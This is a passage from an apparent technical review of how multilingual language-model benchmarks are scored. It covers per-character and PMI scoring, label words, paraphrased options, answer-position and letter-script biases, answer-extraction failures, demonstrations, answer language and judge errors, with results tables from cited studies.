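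Answer probability also depends on absolute length. With per-character scores, the correct answer gets exp(−0.30), or 0.74, in English and exp(−1.05), or 0.35, in Chinese, although the model gives both the same raw probability. The metric can still be used to compare models within Chinese, but a comparison between English and Chinese would partly measure how many characters each script uses.

Dividing by the number of tokens has a similar problem, because tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) often need more tokens for languages other than English. Janeiro and colleagues removed this difference in their experiment with English and Spanish models trained on the same content. They gave each language its own tokenizer, with about five characters per token in both. The English lead on ARC-Easy still depended on the scoring rule:

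| Scoring rule | English model | Spanish model | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 |
| Per character | 66.6 | 60.7 | 5.9 |
| Per token | 65.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| PMI | 61.2 | 56.9 | 4.4 |

None of the rules removes the gap, and the choice of rule changes it by up to 3.6 points. The differences could be larger with a tokenizer designed mainly for English.

### Label words

Classification tasks such as XNLI use the same few label words as the answers to every item, so a bad label word can spoil the whole test. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, used "No" as the Spanish label word for contradiction with the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ. The model gave "No" the highest probability on every item and scored 33 percent, which is chance. With their final setup, it scored 49.7 percent on 300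 Spanish items.

They suggest that "No" won because Spanish shares the token with English. That is plausible for a model trained on English prompts, where "No" is a frequent answer, but they did not test it.

Common English label words such as "Yes" and "No" are often single tokens, while their translations may be rarer or split into several tokens. If the evaluator compares only the first token, two labels that begin with the same token cannot be told apart. If the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, a split label's score also depends on its later tokens, and it is lower when the model gives some probability to other words with the same beginning.

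PMI can reduce a general preference for one label word. But Qian and colleagues calculate log P(a) with no text before the answer, so their version can't remove a preference that the template creates. To remove that preference, the evaluator would have to measure each label word's probability in the same template with the item left out.

### Several wordings for every option

In cloze and hybrid formats, a model may also lose marks because the benchmark's author chose an unusual wording for the correct answer. Janeiro and colleagues propose a method, ParaEval, that gives each option several wordings and keeps the best score:

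```
score of an option = highest ℓ(a) over all its wordings a
```

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up to five alternatives for each option, varying the length and vocabulary, and the original wording stayed in the set. The researchers used each option's highest score rather than its average to test whether the tested model recognizes the answer in any form.

In a preliminary test on ARC-Easy with the 1-billion-parameter English model, using the best paraphrase for only the correct answer raised accuracy by about 8 points, while doing so for only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. These changes are partly automatic, because picking the best of several wordings helps whichever options are reworded. ParaEval is fairer because it rewords all the options.

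The table shows how far the English models led the Spanish ones. These tests used five demonstrations and templates in each model's own language. The ARC-Easy gap was already smaller than in the previous table.

| Test | Parameters | English lead, original wording | English lead, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1 billion | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 1 billion | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 2.7 | 0.5 |
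| MMLU | 8 billion | 3.4 | 0.4 |

In a further experiment, Janeiro and colleagues trained a model on English text that they had translated into Spanish and back, then tested it in English. It scored 2.3 points below the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points below it on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, the gap on ARC-Easy fell to 0.1 points, and the back-translated model led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag. Both models were trained and tested in English, so a difference between languages can't explain the original gaps. Translating the text twice may have lost some content as well as changing the wording, but lost content would not explain why paraphrasing the options closes the gaps.

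ParaEval can lower scores as well as raise them. The English model's ARC-Easy score fell from 72.3 to 70.5 percent, perhaps because clumsy wording had made some of the original wrong answers easy to reject.

The method treats a smaller gap as a better measurement, which is reasonable only if the two models learned the same things. It also treated correct options differently from wrong ones, because Claude first answered each question in its own words and the researchers added this answer to the set only if it was correct. This happened in both languages, so it probably affects the scores more than it affects the language gap. A paraphrasing model that writes good Spanish may also write poor Wolof, in which case the extra wordings would help least where models are weakest.

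### Which setup gives a steady signal

Nobody knows the true ranking of half-trained models, so an evaluator can't check directly which format or metric ranks them most accurately. Qian and colleagues therefore looked for setups whose results behave sensibly during training. They tested 26 models on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Each model had 2 billion parameters and was trained on text in one of these languages. The models differed only in their training text.

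A good setup had to meet three criteria: scores should rise as training continues, the best model should score well above chance relative to the noise, and the models' ranking should stay stable from one saved version to the next. The researchers then compared pairs of setups that differed in a single choice. An option's win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that it won, averaged over the three criteria, with a tie counting as half a win.

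| Option | Win rate, 2-billion-parameter models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice format | 20% | 38% |
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

For the three larger models, which were multilingual and had 7 to 9 billion parameters, cloze format and answer probability still won more often, but by much less. In Norwegian, the hybrid format did best for these models. The format results come only from Norwegian and Finnish, and Qian and colleagues call the differences between small and larger models suggestive because they had only three larger models.

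The scoring rules differed less consistently. Dividing by characters won 55 percent of its comparisons for the small models. For the same models, PMI won 66 percent on separation from chance but only 18 percent on showing progress during training. For the larger models, its win rate on separation from chance fell to 17 percent.

The study also contains the reversal among six Norwegian models mentioned earlier, where a Kendall's tau of −0.6 means that 12 of the 15 model pairs changed order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, ranked first in one setup and last in the other, while two models trained on machine-translated text rose from the bottom to the top. A developer using these results to choose training data would have made opposite decisions depending on the setup.

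| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
| Scoring rule | Raw | Per character |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Rescaling of scores | By chance level | By each task's mean and standard deviation |
| Averaging | Over categories of task | Over tasks |

The scoring rule makes no practical difference here, because dividing a letter's score by its length of one character doesn't change it. That leaves four possible causes, and the study doesn't report how much each contributed. One is the use of answer probability with lettered options. Suppose one model gives each of four letters a 20 percent probability and another gives each 5 percent. Neither favors the correct answer, but the first gets four times the score because it is more familiar with lettered tests.

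For small models, the study advises combining the cloze format, answer probability and per-character scores. Neither setup does this, since setup A includes the least informative metric and setup B the least informative format. The advised combination is also meant for comparing models within a language. Qian and colleagues applied their three criteria to each language separately, so a setup could meet all of them and still be unfair between English and Chinese, as in the example with the two gases.

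### Grammar in 101 languages, measured in four ways

Grammar tests avoid most of the problems with length and wording, because the evaluator can compare two sentences that differ in a single word form. In one English pair, "many details" is followed by "remain" in the correct sentence and "remains" in the other. Chen and Jumelet, in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used 121,305 such pairs in 101 languages to test models from six families. They measured the models' knowledge in four ways:

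- **Direct probability:** the correct sentence has to be more probable than the incorrect one, with no instruction.
- **English cue:** the comparison is the same, but an English statement naming the language comes first.
- **Native cue:** the statement is in the language of the test.
- **Explicit question:** the model sees both sentences and has to reply 1 or 2 to say which is grammatical.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the languages. The six models are the largest tested from each family, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

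| Model | Direct | English cue | Native cue | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six base models | 81.9 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 70.1 |
| Average of their instruction-tuned versions | 78.3 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 76.1 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 82.3 |

The ranking of the last two models depends on the scoring method. Llama leads Gemma by 3 points on direct probability but trails by 25 when both have to answer a question. Answering the question also requires following an instruction about grammar, so Llama's low score doesn't show that it doesn't know the grammar.

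Every method that compares probabilities leaves a wide gap between languages. On direct probability, the base models averaged 97.9 percent in the seven languages with the most web text and 65.3 percent in the 36 with the least. The native cue helped the instruction-tuned models most in low-resource languages and hardly at all in high-resource ones. Chen and Jumelet conclude that the cue reveals knowledge that direct probability misses.

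However, they measured this gain by comparing the native cue with no cue at all. The English cue came within half a point of the native cue on average, so much of the benefit may come from telling the model which language to expect. The native cue was also a substitute rather than a full translation for 13 of the 36 languages with the least text, which makes the result for that group harder to interpret.

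At least for small models, asking a question instead of comparing probabilities directly lowered scores least in the languages with the least text. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B scored 22.8 points lower with the question than with direct probability in the seven best-resourced languages, but only 3.5 points lower in the group with the least text, where its direct scores were already close to chance. Gemma 3 27B scored 3.8 points lower with the question in the best-resourced languages and 4.7 points lower in the group with the least text.

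### The position of the correct answer

Chen and Jumelet put the correct sentence first in about half the questions, so a model that always answers 1 scores about 50 percent. Multiple-choice tests should also spread correct answers evenly across the options, because many models favor a particular option.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two possible reasons why a model may favor one answer option. The model may prefer a letter such as A because it is a common token, or it may prefer a position in the list, such as the last. The study moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. Since D was always last, the test could not show whether those models were avoiding the letter or the position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also moves the correct answer through every position.

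Models differ in which answer position they prefer. *SCOPE* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash and the ChatGPT and Llama models it tested chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favored the last. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the earlier research and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction remains disputed.

Such a preference can change the score gap between two languages if the correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, reports that A is correct for 33.7 percent of 2,816 English medical questions and D for 18.3 percent. Suppose a test with this answer key exists in English and Swahili, and a model knows 80 percent of the answers in English and 40 percent in Swahili. Whenever it doesn't know the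 answer, it chooses the letter it prefers.

| Favorite letter | English score | Swahili score | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.7% | 60.2% | 26.5 points |
| D | 83.7% | 51.0% | 32.7 points |
| Either, with correct answers spread evenly | 85.0% | 55.0% | 30.0 points |

Two models with identical knowledge would differ by 6 points in their language gaps. Translating the questions doesn't remove this difference, since the answer key stays the same. Asking each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and averaging the scores would give both models a gap of 30 points.

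### Latin letters and local letters

Mariya also tested Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model developed for Arabic, on 4,927 Arabic medical questions with English instructions and options labeled with Latin letters. The model often answered with an Arabic letter instead. On average, the Latin letters received 47.6 percent of the probability, while the Latin and Arabic letters together received 92.6 percent. Mariya therefore summed the probabilities of the Latin and Arabic letters for each option.

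Ignoring the Arabic letters would have changed the chosen option for 35.4 percent of the questions. The share of C answers would have fallen from 59.6 to 28.5 percent, but accuracy only from 30.8 to 29.7 percent. The small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that ignoring the letters makes little difference, because chance was 24 percent and much of the change may have replaced one guess with another.

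An older experiment shows that the option letters can matter more than the language of the instruction. *ArabicMMLU* (2024) contains 14,575 questions from Arabic exams, some of which traditionally label their options with Arabic letters. The study combined English and Arabic prompts with Latin and Arabic letters. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models in percent. Chance accuracy is 29%.

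| Model | English prompt, Latin letters | English prompt, Arabic letters | Arabic prompt, Latin letters | Arabic prompt, Arabic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | 47.8 | 38.8 | 47.4 | 38.0 |
| AceGPT-chat 7B | 45.6 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 47.6 |
| Jais-chat 30B | 62.3 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 |

Switching the answer letters from Latin to Arabic lowered BLOOMZ's score by about 9 points, while switching the prompt to Arabic lowered it by less than 1. An evaluator who translated the whole template, including the letters, would have seen a drop of almost 10 points and could easily have blamed the Arabic instruction. The choice of letters also changes the models' ranking, since BLOOMZ scores higher than AceGPT-chat with Latin letters but at least 8 points lower with Arabic ones.

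Some benchmarks avoid the problem by keeping the same letters in every language. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, told its translation model to leave the labels A to D unchanged. But this doesn't control which letters a model writes in its reply. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), a model solving a physics test in Greek used Greek letters for 26 of its answers. The Greek capitals alpha, beta and epsilon look like A, B and E but are different characters, so a program that accepts only Latin letters would mark them wrong, and a person reading the replies might not notice why.

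### When the marking program cannot find the answer

Asking for a free answer avoids option letters and lists, but it can change the gap between languages. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found a larger gap between English and Arabic with free answers than with option letters. It scored the free answers by their similarity to a reference text and attributes the lower Arabic scores mainly to greater variety in wording and word forms rather than to worse medical reasoning.

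*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free answers to questions about the news. In Arabic, GPT-5 scored 32 points higher with multiple choice, but that is a difference of only 8 questions out of 25, so the exact figure is uncertain. Averaged over languages, the difference was 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini. Some difference is expected, because a model can guess from a list, and guessing helps most in languages where it would otherwise get the fewest answers right. The invented model above answers 80 percent of questions correctly in English and 40 percent in Swahili when answers are free, a gap of 40 points. If it had four options and guessed at random on the rest, the gap would be only 30 points.

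Local writing conventions can also cause errors when a program extracts the answer from a reply. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available program for marking the multilingual mathematics test MGSM that treats a point as a decimal sign and drops the zeros after it. The program would read the German 2.000, which means two thousand, as 2. The *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), a smell test in several languages, converts the wide punctuation marks of some scripts to ordinary ones before looking for the answer. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) searches for a closing phrase in each language and uses a language model to find the answer if the search fails.

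Answer extraction can fail far more often in one language than in another. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the prompts asked for the final answer inside a box, written as a short formatting command. Extraction failed for 98.0 percent of Gemma 3 4B's Korean replies but only 13.3 percent of its English ones. After the researchers improved the program that searches Korean replies without a box, the Korean failure rate fell to 1.1 percent. They read 160 of the remaining failures, ten for each model, and found a valid answer in only two.

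They had counted the failures as wrong answers because following instructions in Korean was part of what they wanted to measure. The correction hardly changed the ranking of the models (the old and new orders had a rank correlation of 0.99) because few models were badly affected. But it would have changed a comparison of Gemma's Korean and English scores greatly.

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in six Indian languages. The program found no answer in 54.3 percent of Aya-Vision-8B's replies in Dravidian languages, such as Tamil, and 21.9 percent of those in Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi. The model scored 13.2 points lower in the Dravidian languages, and about two-thirds of that gap depended on how the evaluator scored the missing answers. For GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, missing answers were rare in all six languages.

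Most models may not have this problem on a well-prepared test. In *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual reasoning benchmark, the program failed to find an answer in 3.56 percent of replies from Llama 3.2 3B, the highest rate, and in at most 0.14 percent of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and other recent commercial models. However, these rates are averages over languages, which can hide a failure like Gemma's that affects only one of many languages. Counting failures separately in each language would reveal it.

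## Whether solved examples in the prompt reduce the distortion

If a model answers in a form that the marking program can't read, one remedy is to include solved examples in the prompt, with answers in the right form. An example that ends in "Answer: No" shows the model that the task is to classify a pair of sentences, that the answer is a single word, and that "No" is one of the label words. The instruction normally conveys all this, so its wording should matter less when the prompt includes examples.

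*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. If the demonstrations let the model identify the task, the template's influence shrinks exponentially as more are added, even when the template is misleading. The result depends on assumptions about the model and holds for five of the paper's six prompt formats.

### Four demonstrations and the XGLM templates

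Lin and colleagues also ran the XGLM grid of templates and languages with four solved examples in the language of the test item, which allows a direct check of whether such examples reduce the distortion. The table shows how many points higher Chinese scored than Spanish.

| Template | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| English | +11.0 | +3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| Spanish | −1.4 | −2.9 |
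| Hindi | +5.3 | +0.5 |
| Each language's own | −12.7 | −11.8 |

Solved examples in the prompt make the choice of template matter less when both languages share a template. The gap between the two languages' scores varies by 12.4 points across templates without the examples and by 6.2 points with them. Across the whole grid of templates and languages, adding examples reduces the share of score variation due to the interaction between template and language (together with sampling error) from 34 to 5 percent.

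When each language has its own template, the demonstrations barely help. The Chinese template averages 34.4 percent over the four languages without demonstrations and 35.1 percent with them, which is still close to chance. The English template reaches 47.0 percent. The demonstrations therefore removed most of LT but left T in place. These results come from one base model from 2021, so the same pattern may not hold for others.

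### Eight demonstrations and 14 translation templates

In *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the same XGLM model on translation between English, German and Russian. They used the same eight demonstrations throughout and changed only the template around each sentence pair. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

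The best template, which puts an equals sign between the two sentences, averaged 25.1, while the worst, which puts the name of the language before each sentence, averaged 9.9. The difference is about 15 points, although the paper's text gives it as up to 16.

The meaning of the template hardly mattered. Zhu and colleagues paired each of seven sensible templates with an unsuitable one of similar form, such as "can be translated to" with "can be summarized as". The average scores within each pair differed by at most 0.5 points. The demonstrations evidently established the task even when the template described a different one, but an awkward layout or phrase could still hurt performance.

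The template also affected some languages more than others. Replacing the equals sign with "is equivalent to" lowered XGLM's BLEU score from 26.5 to 4.2 for English to German, and from 22.3 to 9.4 for English to Russian. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, but only the template changed within each language pair. Solved examples therefore do not guarantee that a shared template affects all languages equally.

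### How many demonstrations, which ones and in what order

The number of demonstrations can change a language comparison just as a template can. These are XGLM's scores for Chinese and Russian on the full XNLI development set with the English template:

| Demonstrations | Chinese | Russian | Chinese minus Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 48.0 | 48.2 | −0.2 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 40.0 | +10.4 |

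The best number of demonstrations also differs between recent models. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared 0, 4 and 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved with each increase, Qwen3-8B did best with 4, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with 4 than with none. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that the best number varied with language, model family and model size. A fixed number, such as the five that Qian and colleagues prefer, makes a study easier to reproduce but may suit some languages better than others.

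If an evaluator fits as many solved examples as possible into each prompt, some languages will get fewer than others. XGLM's 2,048-token limit allowed about 32 English examples from a story-completion test but only 19 Burmese ones, because its tokenizer split Burmese into more pieces. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this limit rarely matters for a handful of short examples.

The choice of examples also affects scores. When Lin and colleagues drew 24 XNLI demonstrations at random, one draw contained 14 contradictions and only 4 neutral pairs. Such an imbalance can bias the model toward the most common label. Using equal numbers from each class raised the average score by 1.7 points, but the gain was 3.6 points in Hindi and 0.5 in Spanish.

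The order of solved examples matters because later ones can have more influence. Zhu and colleagues gave a model eight examples of German-to-English translation and reversed the translation direction in some of them. Reversing the first six lowered the score from 37.4 to 30.5, while reversing the last six lowered it to 20.7. An evaluator comparing languages should therefore use translations of the same examples, in the same order, and repeat the test with several sets of examples.

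### The language of the demonstrations

Solved examples are scarce in many languages, so evaluators often use English ones. Lin and colleagues gave the model XGLM 32 solved examples from XNLI in one language and test items in another. They compared the results with zero-shot scores for the same items in human-translated templates.

English demonstrations raised scores in seven of eight languages, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, when each example used a template in its own language. With the English template throughout, the gains were much larger in Thai (7.9 points) and Urdu (7.4), but Turkish and Bulgarian lost almost 5 points each.

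The large gains in Thai and Urdu probably came from the template. On the development set, switching from the translated template to the English one raised the zero-shot score by 11.2 points in Thai and 9.0 in Urdu. Lin and colleagues conclude that a better template generally cancels the benefit of demonstrations in another language. With the English template, demonstrations generally helped only when they were in the test item's language.

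Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, ran a similar comparison on instruction-tuned models, with six demonstrations and an English system message. The demonstrations were in English, in a mixture of widely used languages, or in the language of the test item. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent, averaged over low-resource languages.

| Test | Chance level | English | Mixed | Same as test item |
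|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | About 0% | 57.1 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| XL-WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 50% | 44.4 | 57.1 | 62.9 |
| XCOPA (choose a cause or effect) | 50% | 55.9 | 66.1 | 71.6 |

With English demonstrations, the XL-WiC score was below chance and the Persian score was only 29.7 percent, so many replies probably contained no label the program could recognize. Tu and colleagues allowed only 10 tokens per reply on this test, which left little room for a label after an introductory phrase. With Persian demonstrations, the Persian score rose to 62.3 percent, but much of that gain may have come from more replies containing a recognizable label rather than from a better grasp of Persian.

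Another experiment by Tu and colleagues fits this explanation. They put an unrelated sentence before each English demonstration. On XCOPA, Llama 3 8B scored 48.4 percent when these sentences were in English and 61.1 percent when they were in several languages. Tu and colleagues attribute such gains to having other languages in the prompt. But the sentences had nothing to do with the task, and the lower score is again below chance, so they may mainly have changed how the model worded its answers. Reading the model's replies would show whether this happened.

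English demonstrations also create an inequality between languages, because only the English items get examples in their own language. Demonstrations in a mixture of languages still leave some inequality. For Mistral NeMo on XCOPA, the gap between high- and low-resource languages was 25.2 points with mixed demonstrations and 19.4 points when every item had demonstrations in its own language.

### Format or ability

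*The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether demonstrations do anything that a clearer template can't. The study ran five models on nine datasets covering 56 languages, with English templates and up to eight demonstrations in the language of the test item. Where demonstrations helped, two to four usually gave most of the benefit.

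The chat models often began zero-shot replies with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that", which lowered their automatic scores. The researchers therefore wrote templates that focused on the output format. In the new reading comprehension template, they instructed the model to answer with a single entity, name or number taken directly from the passage, not a sentence.

With the original template, GPT-4 scored 44.0 on the reading test XQuAD without solved examples and 73.2 with four, a gain of 29 points. With the new template, which specified the format, it scored above 73.2 without examples and 79.3 with four, so the examples added at most about 6 points. For GPT-3.5, the gain fell from 23 points to at most 4. For Llama 2-Chat, however, examples remained important in most languages.

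Zhang and colleagues also replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random ones. This lowered GPT-4's XQuAD score by 9.6 points with the original template but not with the new one. This suggests that the correct answers had not been teaching GPT-4 how to read the passages, because random answers should then have lowered its score with both templates.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, marked the same kind of answers in two ways to separate format from ability. They gave Qwen2.5-7B solved examples from GSM8K, a set of English school mathematics problems. In one method, a strict program accepted only answers in the dataset's own format. In the other, they asked the model afterward for just the final number.

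| Demonstrations | Strict program | Follow-up request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The model was learning from the examples where to put the answer, although the strict scores alone would suggest that it was learning mathematics. One example plus an instruction about the format raised the strict score from 3.0 to 83.3 percent, a larger gain than 16 examples produced without the instruction.

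### Recent models

Solved examples can lower the scores of capable models. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6 percent with no examples. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8 percent without examples and at most 74.2 percent with examples from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style distracts these models from the problem. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B did gain from examples, but adding "Let's think step by step" helped it at least as much.

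Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on two English mathematics tests in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They found that common evaluation software misread many zero-shot answers, which made solved examples look more useful than they were. After they corrected the software, recent strong models generally did as well or better without examples. Weaker or older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and LLaMA 2 7B, still gained from them.

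The effect also depends on the task. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three demonstrations lowered scores in mathematics and science but raised them for most models in question answering and summarization. The paper attributes the lower scores to mathematics and science examples that showed only final answers, which led the models to skip their reasoning. Adding more examples doesn't always make models follow the required answer format either. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) links the longer prompts to misformatted answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

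None of these recent studies varies the template, the number of demonstrations and the language together, so they don't show whether demonstrations still stabilize comparisons between languages. Adding demonstrations to every prompt is no longer a safe default, especially for models that reason before answering.

### What a zero-shot language gap contains

When unreadable replies count as wrong, a model's score is

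```
score = r × a
```

where r is the share of replies that the program can read and a is the accuracy among those replies. Suppose a model has these invented results:

| Condition | English r | English a | English score | Swahili r | Swahili a | Swahili score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 98% | 80% | 78.4% | 70% | 70% | 49.0% | 29.4 points |
| Four demonstrations | 98% | 80% | 78.4% | 98% | 70% | 68.6% | 9.8 points |

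The demonstrations made more of the model's Swahili replies readable but did not change its accuracy on readable replies, so they taught it nothing about Swahili or the task. The zero-shot gap therefore overstates the difference in ability by almost 20 points.

A smaller gap between languages is not always more accurate. On PAWS-X, a paraphrase test, Zhang and colleagues found that four demonstrations raised Llama 2's score by 2.3 points in Japanese and lowered it by 10.3 in English. This shifted the comparison 12.6 points in favor of Japanese, mostly because the English score fell.

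To find out what demonstrations contribute, an evaluator could run the same items in both languages under four conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the basic instruction |
|---|---|
| Basic zero-shot | Nothing |
| Zero-shot with format | An exact description of the answer format |
| Demonstrations with random answers | Examples of the items, label words and format |
| Demonstrations with correct answers | All of these, plus the link between each item and its answer |

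The evaluator would score every reply twice, once with the usual program and once by accepting any clear answer. If the format description or the lenient scoring closes the gap as much as correct demonstrations do, the gap came mainly from format. If demonstrations with correct answers help more than those with random answers, and help more in Swahili than in English, the model is also learning something about the task in Swahili from the demonstrations.

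Random answers suit classification better than translation, because translation examples with random answers no longer show the task. When Zhu and colleagues gave XGLM mismatched sentence pairs as examples, its German-to-English score fell to zero. Running all four conditions with at least two templates would also show whether demonstrations make the language gap depend less on the template.

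## The language of the answer and of the automated judge

When a model answers in free text, the evaluator must choose which language to request and how to mark the answer. Many evaluators use a judge model for the marking, and it needs its own prompt. The language of the answer and the wording of the judge's prompt are therefore two more template choices.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model received the English question "When did the Great Fire of London occur?" with a request to answer in French. The model correctly replied "Le Grand Incendie de Londres s'est produit du 2 au 6 septembre 1666", and the judge model gave it 5 points out of 5.

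If the model had replied in English instead, it would have given the right date in the wrong language, and its mark would have depended on the judge's prompt. The prompt in this study told the judge to ignore the language of a correct answer, but a test of a customer service chatbot for French speakers might need to penalize a reply in English. The evaluator also chooses the language of the judge's instructions and of the reference answer. In this study, the instructions were in English, and the judge received reference answers in both French and English.

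### Three languages varied independently

Yeom and colleagues tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They used 960 items from each of three benchmarks: MMMLU, the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, and LSQA, whose questions cover the history, geography and culture of places where each language is spoken. They tested every item in all 36 combinations of question language and answer language, which produced 1,036,800 responses.

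The third language was used for a self-check. The researchers gave each model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of "True" and "False". They call this step the verifier, and it is separate from the judge that marks the answers. The verifier's language can change a model's confidence but not its accuracy, because the answer is already fixed.

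The researchers switched the question, the requested answer and the self-check from English to another language, one at a time, and averaged the results over the five other languages and three benchmarks. In the all-English setting, 39 of the 45 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy by a statistical test. Six of those pairs clearly reversed order when everything was in the other language. Aya Expanse 8B overtook four models and rose from eighth place to fourth, Gemma 3 12B took first place from Qwen2.5-14B, and Llama 3.2 3B passed Mistral 7B. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.51, which means that about 11 of the 45 pairs changed order, clearly or not.

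Some of this may reflect real differences in ability, since Aya's developers trained it specifically for multilingual use. But an automated judge scored two of the three benchmarks, and its errors were uneven. The judge was a modified version of Qwen2.5-14B, yet it scored Qwen2.5-14B's free-text answers 20 points lower than people did. If this gap was even wider outside English, it could have helped Gemma take the lead. The study also used only one template per benchmark, so another set of templates might reverse the order of different pairs.

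The requested answer language mattered most on LSQA. Models got 60.8 percent right when the question and requested answer were both in the language the item concerned, and about 49 percent when neither was. On MMMLU, scores differed by only 2.6 points across the six answer languages, but this is weak evidence about answering in another language because the models had to give the option letter before writing anything in the requested language.

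The language of the self-check could greatly change a model's confidence. In the most extreme of 109 examples, the French answer about the Great Fire, confidence was 1.00 with English or French instructions, 0.18 with Korean, 0.03 with Japanese and almost zero with Chinese or Hindi. On average, the language of the self-check changed the calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by up to 4 percentage points. That was enough to move Llama 3.2 3B from second place to ninth in a ranking by calibration.

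### Answers in the wrong language

Yeom and colleagues also read 972 responses to see which language the models had used. Only 61.4 percent were in the requested language. The table shows the percentages, excluding a few empty replies and refusals.

| Requested language | In that language | In another language | Mixed | Language unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.0 | 38.3 | 9.9 | 17.9 |
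| French | 59.9 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 76.5 | 13.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Japanese | 74.1 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Korean | 66.7 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Hindi | 57.4 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 20.4 |

The "unclear" replies include single letters and short names, which could belong to several languages. About a quarter of all responses were clearly in another language or a mixture of languages.

Replies in a language other than the one requested can distort a comparison between question languages. On TriviaQA, asking the question in English rather than another language raised accuracy by 11.7 points when the requested answer was not in English. Counting only answers in the requested language reduced the gain to 8.1 points, so part of the apparent benefit of English questions came from models that answered in English despite the request. The filtered figure isn't a clean estimate either, because the filter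 removes more responses for some models and languages than for others.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in safety tests that AI safety institutes and government offices jointly ran on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. In one Japanese test, 62 percent of replies were in English. One of the models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42 percent entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese safety score mostly reflects replies in other languages.

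### How a lenient judge can hide a language gap

A judge can make two kinds of error: it can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. If a is the share of answers that are really right, h the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

```
judged score = h × a + f × (1 − a)
```

If the judge accepts a share h of right answers and a share f of wrong answers in both languages, the judged gap equals the real gap multiplied by (h − f). Accepting wrong answers therefore shrinks the judged gap, because the weaker language has more of them. In this invented example, the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers in every case.

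| | English score | Hindi score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Judge accepts 30% of wrong answers in both languages | 82% | 69% | 13 points |
| Judge accepts 30% of wrong answers in English and 60% in Hindi | 82% | 81% | 1 point |

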